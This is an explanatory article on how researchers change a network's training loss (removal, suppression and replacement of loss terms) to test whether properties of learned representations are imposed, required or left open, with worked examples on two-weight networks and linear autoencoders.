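# Changing a training objective to test claims about learned representations

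## The experiment and the questions it can answer

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to minimise a quantity called the loss. During training, the network develops internal activity that nobody specified. Researchers make claims about this activity, for instance that it is sparse or that single units stand for recognisable things. They can test such a claim by changing the loss, training a new network from scratch and comparing it with the old one. The comparison can help to show where a property of the network comes from, or whether the network's performance depends on it.

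A property can accompany good performance in every trained network measured and still contribute nothing to it, so observing trained networks is not enough to show that the property matters. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, apply the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation to neural networks. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Changing the loss is roughly this kind of intervention, though an imprecise one, since a new loss seldom changes only one thing.

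### The parts of the experiment

Most training losses are sums of loss terms. The simplest case is $L + \lambda R$, where $L$ measures error on the task, $R$ measures something else, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much $R$ counts. A term like $R$ is called a regulariser when it is used to steer training towards one kind of solution rather than to score the network's answers.

The standard example is weight decay, where $R$ is half the sum of the squared weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Weight Decay*, a textbook chapter, fits a linear model with 200 inputs to only 20 examples. After training, the weight vector has a length between 13 and 20 with $\lambda = 0$, depending on which of three software libraries runs the code, and between 0.37 and 0.50 with $\lambda = 3$. With the larger $\lambda$, the model fits its training examples less well and new examples better.

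A representation is the set of internal activations that a network computes from an input, usually at a named layer. If the layer has 64 units, the representation of a photograph is a list of 64 numbers. Testing a claim about representations requires a property measure, which is a number for how much of a given property a representation has. The measure might be the share of units that are inactive on a typical input, or the accuracy of a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts some fact about the input from the activations. A probe shows that the activations contain the information but, as Millière and Buckner point out, does not show that the network uses it.

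Training also involves chance. A random seed is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, and it typically determines the initial weights and the order of the data. A run is one complete training from one seed. For *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers trained small language models in groups of five, changing only the seed. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did, so either source of chance alone produced most of the spread. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes such spread as the results "produced by doing nothing at all", and any effect of a changed loss function has to be distinguishable from it. A null result means that the researcher detected no change in the outcome they set out to move.

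### Three questions

A removal test shows whether the property appears without $R$. The experimenter trains a model with $\lambda = 0$, or with a smaller $\lambda$, and measures the property again. The outcome is the property itself, so the null result is that the property persists, which suggests that $R$ was not the only thing producing it.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a removal test on language models and measured its effect on an ability rather than on a property of the activations. A language model's loss is a sum with one term for each position where the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Earlier researchers had noticed that models get better at using their context at about the time they acquire induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.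 They conjectured that these heads are responsible for a wide range of learning from examples in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues removed from the loss every position that such copying could predict, 31.7% of the total, and trained a model with a billion weights from scratch.

After 5,000 training steps, the model trained with the changed objective could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 93.5% for a control that dropped the same number of positions at random. But on 34 tasks that require more than copying, the fully trained model averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for ordinary training. When the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples in the prompt, it scored higher than the ordinary model, 22.1% to 15.1%. These results count against the idea that the ability to do such tasks has to develop from strong copying.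 The main comparison rests on one run per condition, though two supplementary runs on different hardware showed similar trends.

Testing whether performance needs the property takes a separate experiment, a suppression test, which adds a penalty against the property and measures the effect on performance. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) did this for class selectivity, the tendency of single units to respond to one class of image more than to others. The null result is unchanged accuracy, which suggests that the network can do without the property, provided that the property actually decreased.

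That proviso raises the remaining question of whether the property survives a penalty against it while the network still solves the task. This test uses the same runs as the suppression test but looks at the property measure instead of accuracy. The null result is that the property measure does not fall. This suggests that the task and the property are hard to separate, or that the penalty was too weak or missed its target. It also makes the suppression test uninformative, because steady accuracy can't show whether the network needs the property if the property was never removed.

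*Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) trained a network to classify faces by gender while a second network, the adversary, was trained to identify the person from the first network's activations. The first network was penalized when the adversary succeeded. Gender accuracy fell only from 98.8% to 97.9%. An attack classifier trained afterwards still identified the person 30.2% of the time, compared with 33.7% without the penalty and 1.4% for guessing. Because the penalty removed so little identity information, the experiment can't establish whether gender classification needs it.

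Under another penalty, derived from information theory, identity recovery fell to 10.6% at almost the same gender accuracy, 97.7%. On photographs of places, where the task was to tell indoors from outdoors, that penalty reduced recovery of the exact scene type from 31.0% to 2.3%, with guessing again at 1.4%, and lowered accuracy on the task by 1.6 points. Song and Shmatikov conclude that for some tasks it is impossible to keep a network from learning such attributes. The result for places is hard to reconcile with a strong reading of that conclusion, since even a technique they built to undo the penalty's effect raised recovery only from 2.3% to 3.1%.

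A penalty can also seem to succeed when it has not. In one experiment in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), the adversary used in training ended at 49.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. But a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the network was finished, reached 56.0%. Training had stopped the original adversary from recovering the information but had not removed it. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a plain logistic regression recovered the information.

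### What "real or forced" can mean

People often ask whether a property is real or forced by the objective. This question covers three situations. First, training may have produced the property because it minimised $R$, the term the researcher added. Second, the task may require the property, so that every network that solves the task has it. Third, neither $R$ nor the task may determine the property, so that networks with and without it reach equally low loss. The optimiser, architecture and initial weights then determine which kind of network training produces.

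Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out a case where the difference between "left open" and "imposed" is exact. Their network has two layers and no nonlinearity. An input $x$ produces the hidden representation $h = W_1x$ and the output $W_2W_1x$. Now pick any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and replace $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$:

$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x.$$

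The hidden representation has changed from $h$ to $Qh$, but the output and task loss are the same for every input, so no test of the outputs would reveal the change. For example, if $Q$ doubles the activity of one hidden unit, the next layer's weights on that unit are halved, and inputs that differ on that unit now lie further apart inside the network.

Braun and colleagues use the representational similarity matrix as their property measure. This is a table of the inner products between the hidden representations of every pair of inputs. Solving the task puts almost no constraint on this table. One of their networks solves its task perfectly while the representations of the items it has learned trace the outline of an elephant. When they also require the sum of the squared weights to be as small as possible, the table becomes unique. The representation can then vary only through rotation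 or reflection by $Q$, which does not change the inner products.

So the weight penalty imposes the similarity structure. It does not determine what any single hidden unit responds to, because a rotation mixes the units. A property that a regulariser imposes can still be informative about the task. The table that this penalty selects depends only on the training data, and in an example where the items form a hierarchy, it partly reflects that hierarchy.

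Nonlinear networks have the same kind of freedom. Choi and Lee (2018), in *On the Statistical and Information-Theoretic Characteristics of Deep Network Representations*, show that for any deep network with a linear layer, there are infinitely many others with identical outputs but different correlations among the hidden units. They infer that these correlations are irrelevant to performance, which is right for finished networks. Finding out whether training with a penalty on correlation would produce an equally good network requires actually training one. The way a network is found can affect its internals. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), an open-ended search and ordinary gradient training each produced a network that draws the same image of a skull, but the two networks had radically different internals.

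*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a precise criterion for "required". It splits a network into a part that computes the representation and a head that turns the representation into a prediction. The predictions determine a property of the representation only if that property is the same for every permissible pair of parts that yields those predictions. Many properties fail this test because an extra fact about the input can be added to the representation without changing the predictions, as long as the head ignores it. So if the architecture has room for the extra information, accurate prediction alone cannot require a representation to lack it, and claims that a representation is compressed or invariant need other support. Prediction can require that something be present, as when the head reads a bird's species off a layer,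 which must then contain the species.

A removal test identifies imposed properties, since those should weaken when $R$ is removed. If a property persists, the task may require it, or the objective may leave it open and the optimiser may tend to produce it anyway. The removal test can't distinguish these two cases, but a suppression test can, at least in principle, because performance should fall if the suppressed property is required but not if it is open.

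### One network, three answers

In this hypothetical example, which uses invented numbers, a network identifies the species of bird in a photograph. Its loss includes a term $R$ that trains it to classify the background as land or water. The property is background information in the last hidden layer, measured by the accuracy of a newly trained probe, where random guessing would score 50%. Knowing the species is enough to guess the background correctly 70% of the time, because ducks are mostly on water. Each row of the table gives the average of ten runs, and species accuracy typically varies by 0.3 points between seeds.

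| Training loss | Background probe | Species accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task and $R$ | 96% | 95.0% |
| Task alone | 93% | 95.1% |
| Task and a moderate penalty on background information | 71% | 94.9% |
| Task and a strong penalty on background information | 62% | 60.0% |

Nearly all of the background information appears without $R$. The model can perform the task with less of this information than training on the task alone produces, since probe accuracy can fall by 22 points while species accuracy changes by less than it varies between seeds. A penalty can remove some of the information, lowering probe accuracy to about 71%, but lowering it further ruins performance on the task.

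Each of the three meanings applies to a different part of the same range. $R$ imposed the rise from 93% to 96%. The task leaves the range from about 70% to 93% open, and ordinary training happens to fill it. The task requires the rest, because anyone who can tell a duck from a woodpecker can make a fair guess at the background. A researcher who ran only the removal test might call background information intrinsic to the task, while one who ran only the moderate penalty might call it superfluous, and both would be partly right. Real networks rarely divide this cleanly, and researchers usually don't know the 70% figure in advance.

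### Retraining and deletion

Experimenting on a finished network takes less compute than changing how it is trained. The researcher deletes some units or erases a direction in the network's activations, then checks where performance gets worse. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) erase a visual concept such as "oval" from an image model's representation and check whether the model stops recognising the classes that depend on it.

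Deleting parts of a trained network tests what that network relies on, while retraining under a changed objective tests what a network has to learn. Leavitt and Morcos argue for separating these questions, because deleting a unit shows the effect of removing it from a network trained with it in place, but cannot show whether the network needed to learn that unit's property at all. Deletion can also mislead as a test of reliance, since several units may carry the same property, so that losing any one of them does little harm, and other components may compensate for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) addresses this compensation in language models.

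The two methods can give different results without either being wrong. Many language models have massive activations (a few internal values far larger than the rest) and attention sinks (tokens that receive much of the model's attention regardless of their meaning). *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that deleting the massive activations from a finished model also removed the sinks. But in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) changed how models normalise their activations, which is a change to the architecture rather than the loss. This suppressed the massive activations but kept the sinks, without making language modelling worse. The sinks in the finished model therefore depended on massive activations, even though models in general do not need them to form sinks.

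Retraining can address the broader question, but it produces a different network. Even if the new network works without a property, the original may still use it. Deletion is still the better way to learn how one particular model works.

### What an ablation table tests

Papers that introduce a new model often include an ablation table, in which each row reports the score with one component switched off. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a model for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment, has a typical one, intended to show which parts of the model contribute to performance. Two of its rows report the score when the coefficient of a loss term is set to zero and the other settings are held fixed. The comparison uses only the data split on which the model does best.

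Comparing scores with and without each term in the loss is a reasonable way to decide which terms to keep. It does not by itself test a claim about representations, even though the change to the loss may be identical to the one in a removal test. If the score stays the same without a term, the term is dispensable for that score, but the representation may have changed completely or not at all. If the score drops, the term was useful, but perhaps for a reason unrelated to the property it was meant to encourage. To learn about that property, the researcher also has to measure it, with enough runs of each version to distinguish a real difference from variation between seeds.

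## Working out what the objective fixes before training anything

Before running a removal test, a researcher can often calculate whether the objective determines the property. If it doesn't, the initial weights and the optimiser determine it, and a null result may reflect them rather than the loss term. The researcher can use the fiber criterion to work out exactly what a network's predictions imply about its representation, and a formula from calculus to approximate how a trained solution moves when $\lambda$ changes slightly.

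### What the predictions determine

A network can be written as a representation $h$ followed by a head $c$, so that its predictor is $c \circ h$ and its prediction for an input $x$ is $c(h(x))$. Sevetlidis calls the set of all permissible pairs $(h, c)$ with the same predictor a fiber. In these terms, the criterion described earlier is that the predictor fixes a property of $h$ exactly when the property is the same for every pair in the fiber. If two pairs in the fiber differ in the property, knowing the predictor isn't enough to determine which value holds. If all the pairs agree, anyone who knows the predictor can find the value from any pair in its fiber.

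To show that a property is open, then, it is enough to find two pairs that disagree. Adding information that the head ignores supplies the second pair. Take any pair $(h, c)$ and append a quantity $q(x)$, such as whether the background of a photograph is water:

$$h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)), \qquad c^q(u, v) = c(u).$$

Then $c^q(h^q(x)) = c(h(x))$ for every $x$, so the two networks make identical predictions. Any loss that depends only on predictions is therefore the same for both, on any data. But the new representation contains the background, whether or not the old one did.

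Ordinary networks have room for this construction without any new units. A linear head that turns 512 activations into two class scores ignores at least 510 directions in activation space, so the task does not constrain what those directions contain. Sevetlidis also applies the construction to trained networks. Appending a label for the visual style of each image in the OfficeHome dataset raised a probe's accuracy at identifying the style from 66.7% to 100%, without changing any of the networks' predictions. That result was certain in advance. It shows how much a standard measure of a property can change while the predictor stays the same, but it is not evidence about what training tends to produce.

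The criterion depends on which pairs count as permissible, and allowing fewer pairs can let the objective fix a property it would otherwise leave open. Suppose the head never maps two different representations to the same output, which is true of few classifiers. If the network then gives a photograph and its mirror image the same output, it must also give them the same representation, so invariant predictions imply invariant representations.

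Language models are a more useful positive case. A language model turns the text so far into a vector $f(x)$, assigns each possible next token a vector $g(y)$, and gives that token a probability proportional to $\exp(f(x) \cdot g(y))$. Earlier work showed that if two models assign the same probabilities, and their vectors have the same number of dimensions and span the whole space, then one model's representation is an invertible linear transformation of the other's. Such a transformation keeps parallel lines parallel but can change lengths and angles. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to models of different sizes and proves that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them. The output probabilities can therefore fix a linear relation between representations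 without fixing what any single unit does. However, the theorem requires exactly equal probabilities, which two separate training runs never quite produce.

Most training losses also contain terms that depend directly on the weights or activations. Two pairs in the same fiber can then have different losses even though they give the same predictor, so we need to check whether the property is the same at every minimum of the whole loss. A penalty that depends only on the predictor doesn't create such differences, because it has the same value for every pair in the fiber.

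### Same accuracy, different representations

Sevetlidis tested how much this freedom matters in practice on Waterbirds, a dataset where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds against a background of water or land. All the networks started from a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, pretrained on the large ImageNet collection. Besides ordinary training, the study used a narrow bottleneck layer, a variational information bottleneck (which penalises information passed to the head), a penalty on changes in the representation when the image is altered, and a contrastive loss that draws images of the same class together. Sevetlidis ran each method with ten seeds and, for each seed, chose the settings that came closest to the ordinary run in validation accuracy and loss.

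The table gives averages over seeds. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the activations vary.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Background probe | Effective rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 88.7% | 35.7 |
| Narrow bottleneck | 88.3% | 82.1% | 1.9 |
| Information bottleneck | 88.8% | 85.5% | 1.8 |
| Invariance penalty | 89.0% | 89.3% | 20.8 |
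| Contrastive loss | 88.8% | 89.3% | 18.7 |

Effective rank fell from 36 to about 2 without any loss of accuracy, so the task doesn't need a higher rank. Ordinary training didn't determine the rank very precisely either, since its standard deviation across seeds was 18.9. Background information was harder to remove, and a probe still recovered the background at least 82% of the time when the rank was about 2, compared with 50% for guessing.

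These networks match in performance but are not the same predictor, so the study doesn't compare members of one fiber. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background ranged from 54.5% to 63.1% across methods, although the spread between seeds was 8 to 12 points. Because Sevetlidis picked settings for their similarity to ordinary training, the results can't show how strong a constraint the task would tolerate. They do show that very different representations are compatible with the accuracy in a typical results table.

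### How a solution responds to a small change in λ

Suppose that training minimises $L + \lambda R$, and let $\theta$ stand for all the weights. At a minimum the gradient, the list of the loss's slopes with respect to each weight, is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta) + \lambda \nabla R(\theta) = 0.$$

If $\lambda$ rises slightly, the minimum moves, but this equation must still hold at its new position. Differentiating it with respect to $\lambda$ gives

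$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\lambda} + \nabla R = 0, \qquad H = \nabla^2 L + \lambda \nabla^2 R.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the whole loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for $d\theta/d\lambda$ and applying the chain rule to a property measure $\varphi$ gives the response formula:

$$\frac{d\varphi}{d\lambda} = -\nabla\varphi^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla R.$$

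Statisticians call this an influence function. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) uses the same derivation, with $R$ as the loss on a single training example, to estimate how a model would differ without that example. The loss must be smooth and the Hessian invertible. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) notes that under these conditions the formula can track how one particular local minimum shifts.

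The factors are easiest to follow from right to left. $\nabla R$ gives the push the penalty exerts on the weights. $H^{-1}$ converts this push into a displacement, which is small in directions where the loss curves sharply and large in directions where it is nearly flat. $\nabla\varphi$ picks out the part of the displacement that changes the property. The result can be zero, or close to it, in three ways.

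A term in the objective can be inactive at the solution. For example, a penalty on activations above 5 has no gradient if no activation exceeds 4. Removing the penalty would not move this solution, although the penalty may have steered the weights away from other solutions earlier in training.

**The term changes the representation in ways that don't affect φ.** For example, a penalty on a layer's total activity might halve every activation, but this wouldn't change a selectivity index that depends only on the ratio of a unit's responses to different classes.

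**The loss curves too sharply.** The penalty pushes the weights in a relevant direction, but the loss curves so sharply in that direction that they barely move. This is the only case where the null result suggests that the rest of the objective keeps the property fixed, and a larger $\lambda$ might still change it.

A small penalty can have a large effect along flat directions, which are ways to change the weights with little or no effect on the task loss. Suppose a single weight $x$ has task loss $\frac{1}{2}k(x-1)^2$ and penalty $\frac{1}{2}\lambda x^2$. The minimum is at $x = k/(k+\lambda)$, so the penalty's effect depends on the size of $\lambda$ relative to the curvature $k$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, the minimum is at 0.9999, almost where it would be without the penalty. If $k$ is 0.0001, the same penalty moves the minimum to 0.0099.

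When $k = 0$, the direction is exactly flat. Any positive $\lambda$ puts the minimum at $x = 0$, but $\lambda = 0$ leaves $x$ where it started. The Hessian has no inverse at $\lambda = 0$, so the formula doesn't cover the change from a tiny coefficient to zero, which a full removal test involves.

Even where the formula applies, it doesn't predict what happens when someone retrains a network from scratch. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula's estimates with actual retraining after removing one example. The two agreed well for logistic regression, which has a single minimum, and poorly for neural networks. Most of the discrepancy had three sources. Retraining began from random weights rather than the trained ones. The estimates included a damping term, added to make the Hessian invertible, that in effect holds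 the weights near their current values. The original training had also stopped before reaching a minimum. Errors from treating the response as linear were at least ten times smaller in most networks. So the formula describes reasonably well how a trained network would adjust if training continued under a slightly different loss, but it doesn't show whether a new network would develop the property.

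The response can also be estimated without an inverse Hessian. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) sample many settings of the weights close to a trained network, favouring those with low loss, and measure the covariance between $\varphi$ and the change in the loss across the samples. The response is proportional to minus this covariance. For a language model with 3 million weights, they estimated how the attention heads would respond to changes in the mix of training text, without retraining, and used these estimates to separate the heads involved in induction from the rest. The samples stay near one trained network, so this method also describes local adjustment.

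### Two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show how these effects mislead a removal test. It multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and its task is to return an input of 1 unchanged. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+b^2),$$

and the property under test is $a = b$. The predictor is just the product $ab$. Its fiber includes $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, so the task leaves the property open.

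At a minimum, both derivatives are zero:

$$(ab-1)b + \lambda a = 0, \qquad (ab-1)a + \lambda b = 0.$$

Multiplying the left equation by $a$ and the right one by $b$, then subtracting, gives $\lambda(a^2 - b^2) = 0$, so $a^2 = b^2$ whenever $\lambda$ is positive. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the minima are at $a = b = \pm\sqrt{1-\lambda}$. For example, $\lambda = 0.1$ gives $a = b \approx \pm 0.949$. When $\lambda = 0$, every point where $ab = 1$ is a minimum.

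Which of those points training reaches depends on the path. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to minus its derivative above. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = 2a\frac{da}{dt} - 2b\frac{db}{dt} = -2\lambda(a^2 - b^2),$$

because the task's contributions cancel. The imbalance $a^2 - b^2$ shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, and without the penalty it never changes. A start at $(2, 0.1)$ has an imbalance of 3.99. Combining $a^2 - b^2 = 3.99$ with $ab = 1$ gives the end point, $(2.056, 0.486)$.

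| λ | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.949, 0.949) |
| 0.1 | (2, 0.1) | (0.949, 0.949) |
| 0 | (0.1, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| 0 | (2, 0.1) | (2.056, 0.486) |

If every run starts at $(0.1, 0.1)$, the weights begin balanced and training keeps them that way, so $a = b$ with and without the penalty. A researcher who sees this may wrongly conclude that the task requires balance. This is compensation, in which another part of training supplies what the removed term did. More seeds wouldn't necessarily expose it. In a run that starts at $(0.01, 0.03)$, one weight is three times the other, but the run still ends at about $(0.9998, 1.0002)$ because both initial weights are so small that the difference of their squares is negligible. Every small random start would give the same misleading null result. Varying the scale of the initial weights would reveal the problem.

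Reducing $\lambda$ gradually also wouldn't reveal that the penalty is the only part of the objective that makes the weights equal. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the Hessian has curvature 1.8 in the direction that raises both weights together and 0.2 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. The penalty pushes entirely along the first direction, so the response formula gives exactly zero for $a - b$. This is correct, since $a = b$ at the minimum whether $\lambda$ is 0.1, 0.01 or 0.0001.

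The smaller curvature, 0.2, is $2\lambda$ and comes entirely from the penalty, so a tiny change to the penalty's shape can have a large effect. If $b^2$ counts four times as much as $a^2$ in the penalty, the minimum moves from $a = b$ to $a = 2b$. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, the weights are then about 1.414 and 0.707, even though the penalty adds almost nothing to the loss.

The penalty also takes a long time to act. If training starts again at $(2, 0.1)$, with equal penalties and $\lambda = 0.001$, the product $ab$ is within 0.001 of 1 by $t = 10$, but the weights are at about $(2.04, 0.49)$, nearly where they would be without a penalty. The imbalance takes about 350 units of time to halve. *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima* (Ginsburg, 2020) describes the same two phases in a chain of any number of weights, where training first fits the data and the weights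 then drift along the valley of good solutions. Anyone who stops when the task loss levels off will miss most of the second phase.

### Compensation in larger networks

Larger networks have similar conserved quantities. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that gradient flow preserves the difference between the squared norms of successive layers' weights in a broad class of networks, including ReLU networks. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) derives a more general law from symmetries of the loss and shows that an L2 penalty (weight decay) makes the imbalance between layers decay to zero exponentially. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the matching result for adjacent layers with no nonlinearity between them.

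Real optimisers take finite steps, which weakens the conservation. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the initial scale still affects trained networks that classify small photographs. They multiplied the initial weights by 25 different factors, with ten seeds for each. With a low learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each step from a small batch of examples (here 128), all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of their training data, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 epochs, or passes through the data, left the gap almost unchanged.

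Weight decay closed the gap in test accuracy between initial scales when it had enough time to act. Das and colleagues multiply the decay coefficient by the learning rate summed over training, which corresponds to $\lambda t$ in the two-weight problem. With a learning rate ten times higher and no decay, test accuracy still varied by 23.8 points with initial scale. A coefficient of 0.001 brought $\lambda t$ to about 0.94 and the gap to 17.4 points, while 0.005 brought $\lambda t$ to about 4.7 and the gap to less than one point. In the two-weight problem, these values of $\lambda t$ would leave 15% and less than 0.01% of the imbalance.

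The optimiser can also remove most of the dependence on the initial weights without weight decay. Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, reduced the gap to 4.3 points at the low learning rate with no weight decay. AdamW, which adds weight decay, gave 4.7. This comparison would be a null result if read as a test of removing weight decay, for two reasons. Adam had already erased most of that dependence, and the decay was so weak that, by the same arithmetic, $\lambda t$ was only about 0.009, enough to shrink the weights by about 1%.

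The experiments cover one dataset and one family of networks, and they measure test accuracy rather than a property of the representation. But they show that removing weight decay can have a large effect with one optimiser and almost none with another. This matters for any property that researchers attribute to weight decay, including neural collapse, a regular geometry in the last layer of many classifiers. A useful check before running the test is to multiply the weight decay coefficient by the sum of the learning rates over all training steps. If the product is far below 1, weight decay will have little effect along directions in weight space where the rest of the loss is flat.

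### Linear autoencoders

An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. In a linear autoencoder, an encoder matrix $W_1$ maps an input with $m$ numbers to $k$ hidden units, and a decoder matrix $W_2$ maps them back. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error $\|X - W_2W_1X\|^2$ on the data $X$. The best reconstruction keeps the $k$ directions in which the data vary most, known as the top principal directions.

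The task fixes the subspace that these directions span, but not the directions that individual hidden units represent. As in the two-layer networks that Braun and colleagues analyse, any invertible matrix can transform the hidden units if its inverse transforms the decoder. An earlier paper nevertheless reported a theorem, with supporting experiments, that a standard matrix decomposition could recover the principal directions from a trained decoder. This surprised Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, who explain in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) that they checked the code and found that training had included an L2 penalty, as is common practice. The experiments were right, but the penalty produced the result that the theorem attributed to the task. The theorem's author retracted it after they wrote to him.

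Kunin and colleagues prove that adding $\lambda(\|W_1\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2)$ forces the encoder to be the transpose of the decoder, the matrix version of $a = b$. With one input and one hidden unit, their problem is the two-weight example. With $k$ hidden units, the penalty reduces the allowed transformations of those units from all invertible ones to rotations and reflections, so the number of flat directions at the minimum falls from $k^2$ to $k(k-1)/2$, or from 100 to 45 for ten hidden units. The principal directions can then be computed from the decoder, but single units can still be arbitrary mixtures of them.

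The effect of a penalty depends on its form. Kunin and colleagues also analysed $\lambda\|W_2W_1\|^2$, which shrinks the reconstruction but leaves all $k^2$ flat directions because it depends only on the predictor. In an experiment with ten hidden units and 4,000 epochs of training, only the penalty on the separate matrices drew the encoder and transposed decoder together. In the networks Braun and colleagues study, a penalty on the hidden activations and output weights gives a unique table of similarities between items, as does a penalty on all the weights, but the two tables can differ, so the similarities depend on which norm the researcher chose. In their example, the activation penalty produces similarities that reflect the hierarchy in the targets, while the weight penalty mixes this hierarchy with the statistics of the inputs.

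The penalty has to treat the units differently to fix what each one represents. In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) give each hidden unit a different penalty coefficient. The unit with the smallest coefficient then represents the direction in which the data vary most, the unit with the next smallest represents the direction with the next most variance, and so on. As long as no coefficient is large enough to eliminate its direction, every minimum has this arrangement, and only the signs of the directions can differ.

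"Eventually" in their title refers to the same slow drift as in the two-weight example. With two hidden units whose coefficients are 0.01 and 0.02, and data with variances 4 and 1 along their principal directions, the total loss is 0.05958 when the units are correctly aligned. Rotating the units by 45 degrees, so that each mixes both directions equally, raises the loss only to 0.05975 and doesn't change the reconstruction error, so a training curve would hardly show whether the units were aligned.

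Bao and colleagues trained networks with 20 hidden units on handwritten digits. Equal penalties never aligned the units, while unequal penalties aligned them slowly under gradient descent with momentum and faster under Adam. Alignment was slower in networks with more units. On synthetic data with 1,000 input dimensions, the larger networks failed to reach even a loose standard of alignment within 50,000 epochs under either optimiser. A researcher comparing equal and unequal penalties in those networks would have found no aligned units in either condition, even though the units are aligned at every minimum under unequal penalties.

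Bao and colleagues then obtained alignment without any penalty by adding a small rotation of the hidden units to each training step. The rotation leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, and they show that the resulting update is not the gradient of any loss function. Aligned units in a trained autoencoder can therefore come from the update rule alone, and in that case removing terms from the loss would not reveal why the units are aligned.

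## Choosing the change, its strength and its controls

If researchers can't answer the question by calculation, they have to train networks, which means choosing how to change the loss, how strongly and for how long, and which other networks to train for comparison.

### Ways to change the loss

Removing a term is the simplest change, but it removes all of the term's effects. Without weight decay, for example, the weights grow larger, so a training step of a given size changes them by a smaller fraction, which alone might alter the property.

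An added penalty, as in a suppression test, can act against a property that no existing term targets, but it also has side effects. The penalty described in *Flat oceans* (2026) kept the inputs to hidden units away from zero, the point where a ReLU unit switches on or off, but it also increased the size of the weights and made the networks fit their training data less well. Any of these unintended changes, called off-target effects, could explain a later difference in performance.

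Reversing a term's sign turns a penalty into a reward, which can give a larger contrast than removing the term. But most penalties have a minimum but no maximum. In the two-weight network, a negative $\lambda$ rewards large weights. Along the curve $ab = 1$, the task loss stays at zero while $a^2 + b^2$ can grow without limit, so the total loss has no minimum.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, avoided this problem by using different formulas for positive and negative coefficients. They were studying superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Positive coefficients gave ordinary weight decay, which shrinks each feature's vector towards zero. Negative coefficients pulled each vector's length towards 1 instead of letting it grow. With 1,000 features and at most 100 dimensions, moving the coefficient from 1 to −1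 smoothly raised the number of features represented from roughly the number of dimensions to nearly all 1,000. This gives good control over superposition, but because positive and negative coefficients apply different penalties, the results at 0.5 and −0.5 can't be treated as the effects of equal and opposite changes.

The remaining option is to replace the term with one that keeps its side effects but lacks the ingredient under test. Researchers did this when they replaced batch normalisation in BYOL, a method for learning from unlabelled images. Replacement is harder to design than removal, but it leaves fewer explanations for a difference in results. *PENEX* (2025) introduces a classification loss with a penalty on the network's raw class scores, then tests two other penalties on the same scores. Both produced usable classifiers, but neither matched the original on any reported metric.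 The benefit therefore seems to depend on the form of the penalty, not just on having one.

Replacement can also test an explanation of a training feature that isn't part of the loss. Early stopping and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), for example, can act like penalties. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) fit a penalty whose gradient cancels the gradient of the loss at the trained weights as closely as possible. They then remove the original feature and retrain with the fitted penalty. If retraining produces the same weights, the penalty is an adequate substitute, though the original feature may still have worked in some other way.

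### How strong a change

Comparing a term at full strength with no term at all can give the wrong sign. Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, trained a network to transcribe continuous sign language. To its main loss they added an auxiliary loss for naming the sign in each video frame, using rough, automatically generated labels. These are the word error rates, from one run each:

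| Coefficient of the auxiliary loss | Word error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 24.8% |
| 0.17 | 24.8% |
| 2.5 | 23.4% |
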